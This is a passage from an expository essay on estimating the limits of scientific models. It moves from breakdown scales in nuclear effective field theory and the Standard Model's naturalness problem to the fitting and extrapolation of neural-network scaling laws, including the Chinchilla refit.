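The factor 1/Λ_b expresses initial ignorance of the scale. The power 14 is the sum 2 + 3 + 4 + 5, and it stops the formula from favouring whichever Λ_b makes the coefficients smallest. With the numbers from the table, and Λ_b limited to between 300 and 1,500 MeV, the distribution peaks near 540 MeV. About 68% of the probability lies between 380 and 730 MeV.

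That is a wide range, but it comes from a single cross-section at a single energy. One can combine several energies by multiplying their probabilities, provided the energies are far enough apart to count as independent. Using energies between 96 and 300 MeV, Melendez and colleagues estimated about 600 MeV from the cross-sections and a higher value from the spin measurements. Furnstahl and colleagues had earlier used two simpler statistical tests, which gave 68% ranges of roughly 490 to 710 MeV and 610 to 690 MeV. All these estimates are somewhat below the mass of the rho meson, one of the lightest particles the theory leaves out.

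Physicists could not estimate where Fermi's theory breaks down by comparing the sizes of its corrections, because they had only its first term. With one coefficient, they could always choose a scale that made it equal 1. The comparison requires at least two corrections, and in practice more.

Like the error bands, the estimate depends on the assumption that the coefficients are of similar size. If they grow steadily for a reason unrelated to the breakdown scale, the method will still return a value of Λ_b, but an incorrect one.

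### What the wrong breakdown scale does to the bands

If the coefficients stay fixed, the first omitted term after Q³ is proportional to 1/Λ_b⁴, so overestimating Λ_b by 20% cuts the estimated error in half. This underestimate matters most at high momentum. If a physicist uses 600 MeV when the true scale is 450 MeV, the first omitted term at p = 400 MeV appears to be 20% when it is about 62%.

Extracting the coefficients again with the wrong Λ_b compensates for part of the mistake. For the prediction of 78.3 mb at 96 MeV, setting Λ_b to 1,200 MeV halves Q but makes c₃ eight times larger. The 68% band shrinks from ±1.2 to ±0.5 mb, whereas it would have shrunk sixteenfold with fixed coefficients. It is still too narrow to cover the next correction, 0.8 mb. Setting Λ_b to 300 MeV widens the band to ±19 mb, which is safe but useless for a quantity that changes by less than 1 mb at the next step.

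The assumed Λ_b is therefore probably too high if later results fall outside the bands too often, and too low if they fall inside too often. When Furnstahl and colleagues ran this test at every percentage from 0 to 100, the simplest version of the method had results fall inside the bands a little too often with 600 MeV and fitted best with 780 MeV. A less cautious starting assumption fitted best with 660 MeV. Almost every value they tried was compatible with the 16 results at the 95% level, so the test could not determine which was right.

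### A cutoff can look like a breakdown

Physicists cannot use the force as the series gives it, because its behaviour at very short distances leads to infinite results. They suppress the force below some distance R, typically about a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres), and refit the constants to compensate. R is part of the calculation rather than a property of nature, so ideally the answers would hardly depend on it.

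Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner made five versions of their force with different values of the cutoff R. They recommended a Λ_b of 600 MeV for R between 0.8 and 1.0 femtometres, 500 MeV for 1.1 and 400 MeV for 1.2. The physics of protons and neutrons is the same in all five versions. According to Furnstahl and colleagues, the lower values reflect the scale at which the cutoff distorts the calculation, not the scale at which the missing particles start to matter.

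A large R also distorts the relative sizes of the corrections, because it removes much of the pion exchange that should enter with the Q³ and Q⁵ terms, and the constants at Q² and Q⁴ compensate. At a beam energy of 200 MeV and with R at 1.2 femtometres, the successive cross-sections are 17.2, 22.5, 25.0, 38.6 and 38.3 mb. The simple rule gives a 95% band of ±10 mb after the Q³ term, but the next correction is 13.6 mb. After the Q⁴ term, the 68% band is ±9 mb and the next correction is only 0.3 mb. With R at 0.9 femtometres, the cross-section is already 42.6 mb after the Q³ term and changes little afterwards.

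The bands are too narrow at one step and too wide at the next, so the two errors can cancel in an average success rate. Melendez and colleagues found the problem by checking each step separately. The probability distributions for Λ_b also showed signs of trouble. For the largest R, most of them favoured values even lower than 400 MeV, and some put weight on values for which Q was above 1 at the energies in use. Taken literally, this would mean that the series had already broken down at those energies. Melendez and colleagues concluded that their statistical model did not describe these versions and that no estimate of Λ_b from them was warranted.

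### Estimates that move

At still lower energies, physicists can leave out the pions too and describe nucleons as interacting only on contact, much as in Fermi's theory. This simpler theory should break down at around the mass of the pion, the lightest particle it omits. In *Bayesian analysis of nucleon-nucleon scattering data in pionless effective field theory*, Bub, Piarulli and colleagues (2024) made the first statistical estimate of the theory's breakdown scale, Λ_b, by fitting it to scattering data together with the constants of the force and the typical size of the coefficients.

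The 95% range for Λ_b was 50 to 63 MeV with terms up to Q² and 72 to 89 MeV with terms up to Q⁴. The two ranges do not overlap, and both are far below 138 MeV. Bub and colleagues excluded any Λ_b below the highest momentum in their data, which was about 48 MeV for beam energies up to 5 MeV. The lower range begins just above that limit.

A breakdown scale should not depend on how many terms someone has calculated. Bub and colleagues attribute the shift to the rule they used to decide which terms belong at which order. They borrowed it from the theory with pions, but most specialists use a different rule for the theory without pions. If the rule places an important term too late in the series, the corrections do not shrink as the formula assumes, and this mismatch distorts the estimate of Λ_b. Either estimate alone would have looked precise, with a 95% range no more than 17 MeV wide, but the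 disagreement between them exposed the faulty assumption.

A reliable error estimate matters most where no experiment can check the answer. The Sun gets most of its energy from a chain of reactions that starts when two protons fuse. At solar energies this fusion happens too rarely to measure in a laboratory, so physicists have to calculate its rate. In *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory*, Barlucchi, Gnech and colleagues (2026) calculated it with seven versions of the nuclear force and estimated the best breakdown scale for each.

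| Version of the force | Best Λ_b |
|---|---|
| NVIa | 750 MeV |
| NVIb | 500 MeV |
| NVIIa | 800 MeV |
| NVIIb | 475 MeV |
| EMN450 | 450 MeV |
| EMN500 | 475 MeV |
| EMN550 | 475 MeV |

The estimates vary with the cutoff, although the two highest are close to the mass of the rho meson, where one might expect the theory to fail. NVIa and NVIb belong to the same family and were fitted over the same range of energies, but they differ in their cutoffs, as do NVIIa and NVIIb. In both pairs, the shorter cutoff distances lower the estimate by 250 MeV or more. Epelbaum, Krebs and Meißner had found the opposite trend, so there is no simple correction.

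The calculation also contained little information about Λ_b. All its energies were below 0.03 MeV, so low that Q was the pion mass divided by Λ_b throughout. The earlier studies could compare coefficients at several quite different momenta, but this one in effect had only two or three corrections at a single momentum.

Barlucchi and colleagues took a weighted average of the seven values and used 550 MeV for all of them, although none of the seven had a best value between 500 and 750 MeV. The choice considerably affects the estimated truncation error. One of the two series in the calculation stops at Q³, and with coefficients of 1, its first omitted term would be 0.9% for a Λ_b of 450 MeV, 0.4% for 550 MeV and 0.09% for 800 MeV.

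The study's final result for the quantity that sets the fusion rate has an uncertainty of 0.6%. Most of this comes from slight differences between the results of the seven versions of the force, not from the omitted terms. According to the study's figures, these differences account for about 87% of the variance, the square of the uncertainty. Knowing Λ_b exactly would not remove them.

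## The Standard Model: an expected breakdown that has not appeared

Many physicists expected the Standard Model to start failing at around 1 TeV. Experiments at the LHC have searched at and above that energy for more than a decade, and the theory still works. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that physicists know where their theories stop applying, because similar reasoning gives sensible answers for nuclear forces.

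### Why physicists expected new particles near 1 TeV

The estimate starts from a constant, μ², that determines the Higgs boson's mass. Its measured value is about −(100 GeV)². Quantum theory adds corrections to this constant because the Higgs boson interacts with other particles. The largest comes from the top quark, the heaviest known particle, and Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, gives it as

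−(3y²/8π²) Λ²

where y is the strength of the top quark's coupling to the Higgs boson, about 1, and Λ is the Standard Model's breakdown scale. Smaller corrections from other particles also grow as Λ². The measured μ² is the sum of all these corrections and a starting value, which presumably comes from whatever theory replaces the Standard Model.

| Λ | Size of the top quark's correction, relative to the measured μ² |
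|---|---|
| 0.5 TeV | 1 |
| 1 TeV | 4 |
| 3 TeV | 34 |
| 10 TeV | 380 |
| 1,000 TeV | 4 million |
| 10¹⁶ TeV | 4 × 10³² |

The last row is the Planck scale, where gravity's effects on single particles become too strong to ignore. If the Standard Model held up to that scale, the starting value and the corrections would have to cancel to about 32 digits. Nothing forbids such a cancellation, but many physicists find it implausible without a reason, and they call a theory natural if it doesn't need such a cancellation. *Hierarchy Problem Redux* (Wells, 2025) quotes Leonard Susskind, who in 1979 required a theory's observable properties to be "stable against minute variations of the fundamental parameters". The hierarchy problem is the question of why the Higgs boson is so much lighter than the Planck scale.

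A common objection is that Λ is only a device for calculation, and that one standard method makes the Λ² terms vanish. Peskin replies that any heavier particle affecting the Higgs boson brings back a correction of the same form, with the particle's mass in place of Λ.

The most popular solution was supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner whose correction has the opposite sign. The corrections cancel completely only if each particle and its partner have equal masses, so the partners should not be much heavier than the Higgs boson. Peskin recalls that masses above 1 TeV already required some fine-tuning, and that rival theories pointed to new particles at 1 to 3 TeV. *Supersymmetry, Part II (Experiment)* (D'Onofrio and Moortgat, 2025) reports that fits to the data available before the LHC favoured 500 to 1,000 GeV for squarks and gluinos, the partners of quarks and of the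 gluons that bind them. *Is nature natural?* (2024) reports that Steven Weinberg wrote that he and many other physicists were "reasonably confident" of finding supersymmetry.

*Cosmological consequences of spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2025) calls naturalness a powerful tool with a good record, though with no guarantee of working at ever higher energies. But *The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) notes that physicists applied it to one case in that record, the mass of the charm quark, only in retrospect, which is weaker evidence than a prediction.

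### What the LHC has and has not found

The LHC found the Higgs boson, as the unitarity argument had led physicists to expect, but none of the particles that naturalness called for. D’Onofrio and Moortgat summarise the limits on supersymmetry:

| Hypothetical particle | Excluded up to about |
|---|---|
| Gluino | 2.45 TeV |
| Squarks of the two lighter families | 1 to 1.9 TeV |
| Top and bottom squarks | 0.6 to 1.2 TeV |
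| Partners of the W, Z, photon and Higgs boson | 0.4 to 1.1 TeV |
| Partners of electrons and similar particles | 0.7 TeV |

Preliminary results from the LHC's latest run, which ended in 2026, have moved some of these limits slightly. Wahlberg (2026) gives about 2.5 TeV for gluinos and up to 1.4 TeV for top squarks in some scenarios.

The limits do not cover every case. Most assume that the lightest supersymmetric particle is very light and that heavier ones decay in a single way. If the lightest one weighs more than about 1.2 to 1.6 TeV, the searches set no limit on gluinos. Partners of the Higgs boson are also hard to detect when their masses are nearly equal. In that case, the ATLAS Collaboration's *ATLAS surpasses LEP limits in search for compressed higgsinos* reports exclusions only up to 126–199 GeV, depending on the mass difference.

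The top squark is especially important because it would cancel the top quark's correction. By the crude measure in the first table, a top squark mass of 1.2 TeV requires a cancellation of only about one part in five. Detailed calculations for particular supersymmetric theories give a finer required cancellation, so the searches have made the simplest versions less plausible without excluding supersymmetry in general.

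Physicists also look for indirect signs of heavy particles. *Most comprehensive study yet of the Higgs boson at CMS* (Brigham, 2026) reports that the largest study so far of the Higgs boson with CMS data found no significant deviations from theory. The main disagreement with theory concerns B mesons, short-lived particles that very occasionally decay into a lighter meson and two muons. LHCb, another LHC experiment, measured how often this happens and at what angles the products emerge (*Comprehensive analysis of the B⁰→K*⁰μ⁺μ⁻ decay*, 2025). Most of the measured quantities agree with the Standard Model, but fits to the data in *Recent results in b → sℓℓ transitions at LHCb* (2026) put one constant about four standard deviations from its predicted value. Fits that include related decays show discrepancies of up to six standard deviations, according to *Model-independent measurement of the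 transversity amplitudes of the B⁰→K*⁰μ⁺μ⁻ decay* (2026).

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five standard deviations, but here the prediction is uncertain. Torbet (2026), in *‘Very, very exciting!’*, explains that charm quarks affect the decay in a way that is very hard to calculate. A mistake in that calculation could look like a new particle, and more data would not correct the mistake, as with the student's pendulum. CMS has seen a similar discrepancy with different equipment, which makes a fault in the LHCb detector less likely but doesn't show whether the calculation is right. Even if a new particle is responsible, these decays would mainly reveal the ratio of its coupling to its mass, as Fermi's constant did for the W, so they would not show whether its mass is near 1 TeV.

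Further evidence from the LHC will come slowly. The collider shut down in 2026 for an upgrade and is due to restart in 2030 (Conover, 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*). The upgraded machine will produce far more collisions but at nearly the same energy.

### The energy of empty space

The second failed estimate, for the energy of empty space, is far worse. In quantum theory even empty space has energy, and by the same reasoning its natural density is about Λ⁴. Particle physics experiments can't detect this energy because they measure only energy differences. But in general relativity all energy gravitates, so the energy of empty space would act as a cosmological constant, a term that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate.

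Astronomers have measured the acceleration, and it corresponds to a tiny energy density. Koberinski puts the mismatch at about 60 orders of magnitude if Λ is 1 TeV and about 120 if Λ is the Planck scale. The estimate depends on the fourth power of Λ, so each tenfold increase in Λ adds four orders of magnitude to the mismatch. To match the observed value, Λ would have to be about 0.002 electronvolts, which is roughly a thousandth of the energy of a photon of visible light and far below energies at which the Standard Model works.

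Supersymmetry would make these energies cancel too, but again only if each particle had the same mass as its partner. With partners at 1 TeV or more, a mismatch of about 60 orders of magnitude would remain.

The comparison also assumes that the energy of empty space gravitates like any other energy, and that physicists can combine the Standard Model and general relativity into a single effective theory. Neither assumption comes from the Standard Model. Koberinski and Smeenk, in *Λ and the limits of effective field theory*, reject the second. They regard the absurd result as a proof by contradiction that general relativity is not an effective theory in every setting.

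### Koberinski's argument

Most possible additions to the Standard Model shrink as Λ rises, like the later terms in the nuclear series, but the Higgs mass and the cosmological constant grow. Physicists can therefore infer Λ in two ways, and Koberinski argues that the answers conflict.

A strict standard of naturalness applied to the Higgs mass puts the cutoff energy Λ below about 1 TeV, and a loose one allows up to about 1,000 TeV. Koberinski infers that Λ is far above 1,000 TeV, because precise measurements have shown no clear sign of the terms that shrink as Λ grows. He was writing in 2024, before the latest B-meson results. Both inferences are made within the effective-theory framework and assume that the unknown constants are of ordinary size. The two estimates conflict, and Koberinski describes the Standard Model as "failing to delimit its own domain of applicability".

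He does not think that this makes the theory's predictions wrong. They agree with experiment better than the framework gives physicists any reason to expect, so he locates the problem in their account of how the Standard Model relates to its successor. He considers four responses:

1. Keep looking for a natural theory, such as a new version of supersymmetry.
2. Give up naturalness but keep the rest of the framework.
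3. Treat the Standard Model as a theory in its own right that contains no information about its successor.
4. Conclude that the successor will not be an effective field theory of the familiar kind.

Koberinski prefers the fourth for people who build new theories, because the framework still works well for older theories and for solids. He wants experimenters to keep using the framework, though, because it sorts possible deviations by their likely importance. Without that ordering, they would face 2,499 possible new terms at the first level of correction alone.

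The conflict is less sharp than it appears from his figures. The LHC has not come close to testing the loose limit of 1,000 TeV, so if we use that limit, the argument depends entirely on the precise measurements. Those measurements imply a very high Λ only if the constants in front of the shrinking terms are about 1. A symmetry in the successor theory could make some of these constants much smaller, which would allow a lower Λ.

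### Three replies

One reply is that naturalness was only an expectation about unknown constants. The probabilities calculated in the Standard Model still add up to 1 if two large numbers cancel, and physicists can measure the Higgs mass and put it into the equations. A contributor to *Particle Theory and Theoretical Cosmology* (2025) goes further and argues that naturalness was never a valid guide, because particle masses can't be calculated within theories like the Standard Model. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) treats naturalness as a reasonable expectation that met a contrary result, and argues that the talk of crisis that followed shows physicists had considered it much more certain than that.

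Peskin agrees that the Standard Model can be extended to the Planck scale, but he objects that accepting μ² as just a measured value means giving up on explaining it. He wants a physical mechanism for the Higgs boson's behaviour, like those physicists have found for magnets and superconductors. Unlike Koberinski, he thinks ordinary quantum field theory may still supply one. A theory would need to explain only a modest gap between the Higgs boson and the next particles, though he admits nobody is very impressed with the existing proposals.

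A second reply is that a theory's predictions don't suffer when it keeps working past its estimated limit. If Λ is higher than physicists thought, the neglected terms are smaller and the Standard Model is more accurate at LHC energies. I think this reply is right about the predictions, but it doesn't make the estimate right. Someone who gives up naturalness has no comparable argument for where the Standard Model stops applying.

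The third reply is that the separation of scales may fail. Effective theories work because events at low energy depend very little on the details at high energy. The philosopher Porter Williams takes naturalness to mean this independence, so giving it up would undermine the framework of effective theories. *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024) accepts that the separation has broken down and infers that the Higgs boson is fundamental, not a stand-in for something deeper.

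The first table shows that if Λ is at the Planck scale, changing the starting value by one part in 10³² would change μ² by about four times its measured value. But once physicists have measured μ², other low-energy predictions hardly depend on the details at Λ. The theory therefore remains usable, though its lack of an explanation for the value of μ² may count as a failure.

### Does success within a range justify belief?

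Fermi's formula was very accurate at low energies, even though it wrongly assumed that particles meet at a point. This raises the question of how much of a theory's description people should believe, even where its predictions are good.

David Wallace, Williams and James Fraser have defended versions of the view that effective theories offer a principled way to decide which parts of a theory to believe. Physicists can vary the unknown high-energy theory and calculate which low-energy features stay the same. On this view, those features deserve belief because they should survive whatever theory comes next. Defenders can say that the point interaction in Fermi's theory was never such a feature, because low-energy experiments could not resolve it.

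Laura Ruetsche objects that the calculation varies the high-energy theory only among effective field theories, so it does not show that anything will survive if the successor is of another kind. She points out that nobody can guarantee the successor will fit the framework. Koberinski goes further, arguing that the Higgs mass and the cosmological constant give positive reasons to think it won't.

The objection threatens claims about what exists more than predictions. The Standard Model's tested predictions will remain accurate under the tested conditions, whatever theory replaces it. Ruetsche disputes the inference from that accuracy to the truth of the model's description of what exists, and pointing to the accuracy alone doesn't answer her.

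### Hard, estimated and expected limits

The physics cases involve three kinds of limit, which differ in what they rest on.

| Kind of limit | Grounds | Example | If the theory works beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Consistency | About 620 GeV for Fermi's simple formula | Impossible unless the derivation contains a mistake |
| Estimated | Data on how the theory's corrections behave | About 600 MeV for the nuclear theory with pions | The estimate and the error bands need revising |
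| Expected | A view of which constants are typical | About 1 TeV for the Standard Model | The view was wrong, or this case is unusual |

A theory with a hard limit can still fail before reaching it, as the W boson showed. Estimated and expected limits differ partly in degree, because both assume that unknown constants are of ordinary size. For nuclear forces, physicists can test this assumption against several known coefficients. The Higgs mass is a single number, and any Λ can reproduce it with a suitable starting value, so physicists could test the expectation only by building a collider and looking for the breakdown.

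Now that the Higgs boson has been found, the nearest firm reason to expect the Standard Model to fail is gravity at the Planck scale, about 10¹⁵ times the energies the LHC reaches. Peskin considers a proposed collider that would study collisions at about 10 TeV and cost around $10 billion. Unlike the LHC, it would not have a guaranteed discovery, so he urges theorists to develop models that give specific reasons to expect new particles at 10 TeV.

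## Scaling laws: predicting a large model's loss and test scores from small models

An AI developer has an advantage over the physicists who want a 10 TeV collider, because it can build small, cheap versions first. The standard formula for extrapolating from them is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to the limited amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which exists because text is never fully predictable.

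Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to finished training runs. For one well-known set of runs, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated E at 1.817, A at 482, B at 2,085, α at 0.348 and β at 0.366. With that α, a model ten times larger has a size term 55% smaller. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives

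L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

At this loss, the model typically assigns a probability of about 14% (e^−1.974) to the token that actually comes next.

### A bigger model or more text

Training takes computing power roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model only by using less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to find the best balance, and advised putting most of any extra computing power into model size. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that they found the best model size to be proportional to C^0.88, where C is the computing power. Under this rule, a developer with 100 times as much computing power would make the model 57 times as large but use only 1.7 times as much text. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, this advice led developers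 to train early language models, including GPT-3, on too little text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the advice in 2022. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. With 100 times more computing power, the model should be 10 times larger and train on 10 times more text. They used this rule to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If computing power grows by a factor of 10,000, Kaplan's rule gives a model 33 times larger than Hoffmann's.

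Such a mistake wastes computing power. Suppose a developer with Chinchilla's computing budget had made the model ten times larger and trained it on a tenth of the text. With the constants above, the reducible loss would have been 35% higher than Chinchilla's. A run that balanced model size and text well could have reached the same loss with about a fifth of the computing power.

To find the cause of the disagreement, *Resolving Discrepancies* first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the set-up one step at a time.

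| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.88 | |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Also correcting the warmup | 0.60 | 0.57–0.63 |
| Also tuning the optimiser | 0.52 | 0.49–0.54 |

Warmup is an initial period of training in which the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, takes small steps. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is the entire training run of a 79-million-parameter model. The optimiser's best settings also depend on the size of the model. All these choices affected small models most, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

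The uncertainty ranges in the table do not overlap. Like the student's interval for g, none of them covers errors in the rest of the set-up.

*Small-Scale Experiments* attributes most of the problem to poor tuning. It fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. It found no scaling law after trying 4 combinations of training settings at each size, a clear but imprecise one after 64, and an accurate one only after 256. Small models are harder to tune. About 8% of random settings came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. The method of counting parameters made little difference. This is compatible with the large effect of the last layer in the table, because the two studies measured different things. A formula can predict loss well under several ways of counting, even if each leads to different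 advice about the best model size.

### Confidence intervals fifty times too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues derived their rule in three ways. In one, they fitted the formula for L(N,D) and reported that the exponent for the best model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues thought this range implausibly narrow. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of 240 runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

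Their own 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the reported one. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the reported precision would have required about 600,000 runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

A lead author on the Hoffmann paper later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. To calculate the interval, the team had repeated the fit on many resampled versions of the data. Each repetition also stopped early, close to where it had started, so the estimates hardly varied.

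Stopping early also gave the wrong constants, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods, so the re-analysis supports the advice about balance and rejects only the published formula. The next table compares the losses that the two sets of constants predict.

| Model | Original constants | Corrected constants |
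|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 7 trillion parameters, 140 trillion tokens | 1.750 | 1.848 |

The two formulas predict almost the same loss within the range of the experiments. Their predictions differ by about 3% for Chinchilla, and by nearly 6% for a model 100 times larger trained on 100 times more text. Most of the difference comes from the irreducible loss, E, which can't be determined from small models because their losses are too far above it. E was 1.693 in the original fit and 1.817 in the corrected one.

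Whether two designs share a fitted value of E can change which one seems better. *Small-Scale Experiments* compares putting the layers that rescale the numbers inside a network before each block of computation with putting them after it. If each design has its own E, the fits predict that the second will overtake the first at sizes beyond those tested, but if they share one value, the first stays ahead. The researchers preferred the first design, partly because it did better near the tested sizes, where they considered the fits most reliable.

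### What a small error in an exponent does

If a fit is right at some starting size but its exponent is off by δ, its predicted reducible loss for a model S times larger is off by a factor of S^δ.

| Error in the exponent | 100 times larger | 10,000 times larger | 1,000,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 20% | 32% |

The second row is realistic, since Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of both α and β at 0.02.

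Rounding alone can cause a larger error than this. Hoffmann's paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source file gave it as 0.2849. Nobody adjusted B to compensate for the rounding, so the data term becomes too large as the data set grows. The error rises from zero at one token to about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens, a typical data set size.

Researchers usually report errors as percentages of the total loss, which makes them look smaller. For Chinchilla, the reducible loss (the part that training can improve) is only 8% of the total, so a 1% error in the total corresponds to an error of about 13% in the reducible loss.

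### Predicting runs that the fit has not used

Researchers can test an extrapolation by leaving out the largest runs, fitting the formula to the rest and comparing its predictions with the runs they left out. A more demanding test is to train the large models only after making the fit, so that nobody can choose a formula to suit their results. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this for models that learn from particle-collision data. The five new models used up to 113 times the computing power of the largest run used in the fit, and the predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

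Other tests in 2026 also gave small errors. *InfoLaw* (2026) presents a law for text of mixed quality, some of it repeated. Its predictions for new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters had an average error of 0.15% and a maximum error of 0.96%. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports larger errors, of 5% to 8%, for predictions of larger models from smaller ones. But errors on the runs used to fit the law were already about 5%, so extrapolating added little error.

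Leaving out the floor E can make a forecast much less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used Pythia, a family of open models, to predict performance on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. A power law without a floor had errors of about 22% on the larger models. Adding a floor reduced the error to 6% for one version of Pythia and 10% for the other.

A test of this kind can also provide an error estimate for untried sizes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a law to models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, then left out each size in turn, repeated the whole fit and measured the error at the omitted size. The paper treats the error at 680 million parameters as the minimum to expect for its forecasts at 1 and 2 billion. This doesn't show how much larger the error might be, but it is based on a measurement of extrapolation.

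### A formula for repeated data

Hoffmann's formula describes training in which the model sees each piece of text once. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, list three ways in which it fails elsewhere:

1. The predicted loss becomes infinite as the data shrink to nothing. A real model can do no worse than an uninformed guess, which for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens means a loss of 10.37. With Besiroglu's constants, the formula gives a loss above that whenever the training text is shorter than about 3 million tokens.
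2. The predicted loss always falls as the model grows. In practice, a model that is too large for its data can memorise them and do worse on new examples.
3. The formula has no way to distinguish a billion different tokens from 100 million tokens read ten times.

Their replacement is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of an uninformed guess, T is the number of examples seen, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and memorisation. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀.

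When h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h − h². Without the memorisation term, the first part of this series is Hoffmann's formula. So h acts as an expansion parameter here, and the first neglected term changes the reducible loss by a fraction of about h. With Besiroglu's constants, h is about 0.09 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and about 0.02 for Chinchilla. Unlike the pendulum's series, this one does not follow from a known equation. Bryant and Liu chose h/(1 + h) because it has the right limits, and they acknowledge that other expressions do too. h also does not indicate an upper limit, since it shrinks as models and data grow.

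They tested the formula on nine sets of runs, first predicting the tenth or so with the most computing power, then those with the most data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. On a set of language models trained on repeated text, its error was about 5% for the largest data sets, compared with 11% for Hoffmann's formula. It did badly on small models trained on children's stories, where its error for the runs with the most computing power was about 18%, compared with 8% for an older formula for repeated data.

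Bryant and Liu state that each fit covers one type of network, one source of data and one training recipe. Anyone who changes any of these has to fit the constants again. The formula predicts only the loss on new examples from the same source, and Bryant and Liu explicitly exclude test scores and sudden new abilities.

### Formulas with bends

On logarithmic axes, a power law without a floor is a straight line. Some measurements follow one line and then bend into another, and a "broken" scaling law describes this behaviour. With a single bend, it can be written as

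y = b x^−c₀ × (1 + (x/d)^(c₁/f))^−f

where y is the error or loss and x is the size, data or computing power. While x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and y falls as x^−c₀. Far above d, y falls as x^−(c₀+c₁). The constant d sets the position of the bend and f its sharpness. A negative c₁ makes the curve flatter, or even makes it rise.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend this to several quantities that change at once, such as model size, data, training steps and the size of each step. Their unified formula extrapolated most accurately on 14 of 23 image-recognition tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Three of the other formulas tested were simplified versions of it that can in principle reproduce exactly the same curves. Because these extrapolated worse, Caballero and colleagues attribute the improvement to the unified formula's structure,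 for example to how it represents floors and memorisation.

Three of the 2026 papers tested their formulas on Hoffmann's runs, with different choices of which large runs to predict.

| Paper | Error of a standard power law | Error of the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Caballero and colleagues | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* | 1.3% | 0.8% |

The improvements are real, but three different formulas beat the standard one on the same data, so their success does not show which is right. Similarly, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review by physicists, warns that the exponents of scaling laws are not necessarily universal, since they can change with how the network learns and how researchers prepare the data. Even the power-law form may be an artifact of fitting too few alternatives.

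A formula with bends can describe a change of direction, but fitting it to runs far from a bend cannot reveal that bend. Caballero and colleagues studied this with a puzzle in which a network sees 40 binary digits and must work out whether the number of ones among a particular four of them is odd or even. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. Their formula predicted the later improvement when each data point was the average of more than 100 runs. Even in simulated measurements without noise, the fitted points had to lie close enough to a bend for the formula to predict what came after it. They do not give a general rule for how close. Some theories of neural networks try to calculate where a scaling law will end.

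### A scaling law with its limit marked

Researchers can measure how accuracy scales without such a theory. Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, trained networks to describe the lowest-energy state of a grid of interacting quantum spins. They measured accuracy with a score that is zero for a perfect answer, and found that the score fell as a power law in computing power. Ten times more computing power made the score about 20 times smaller for the easiest of four systems, but only 2.5 times smaller for the hardest.

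Their main results used networks with two to eight layers. In a section on the validity of scaling laws, they report testing networks with up to 20 layers to see where the law would fail. Beyond 12 layers, the score stopped improving as predicted, and they shaded that region grey in their chart.

To find out why the score levelled off, Rende and colleagues increased the number of random samples used in training from 16,384 to 20,480. The score levelled off in the same way, which suggested that sampling was not the main problem. They suspect that the training procedure fails to find good solutions for very deep networks, and that a better procedure could extend the law's range.

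They also took the limit into account when choosing a design. Building the grid's symmetries into a network and processing the grid in smaller patches improved the score. According to the scaling law, an ordinary network would need about 40 layers to match it. Since the law does not hold at that depth, they recommended using the symmetries instead of very deep networks.

The evidence for the limit is narrow. The researchers looked for it in only one of the four systems, at one grid size, and increased the number of samples by only 25%. Their explanation for it is untested. But a reader can tell how far the law held, what happened beyond that point and which explanation the researchers had checked.

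### Why steady progress can look sudden

People who use or regulate AI usually care less about loss than about what a model can do. To predict a large model's test score from small models, researchers first predict its loss from computing power, then predict the score from that loss. The second prediction is often much less reliable.

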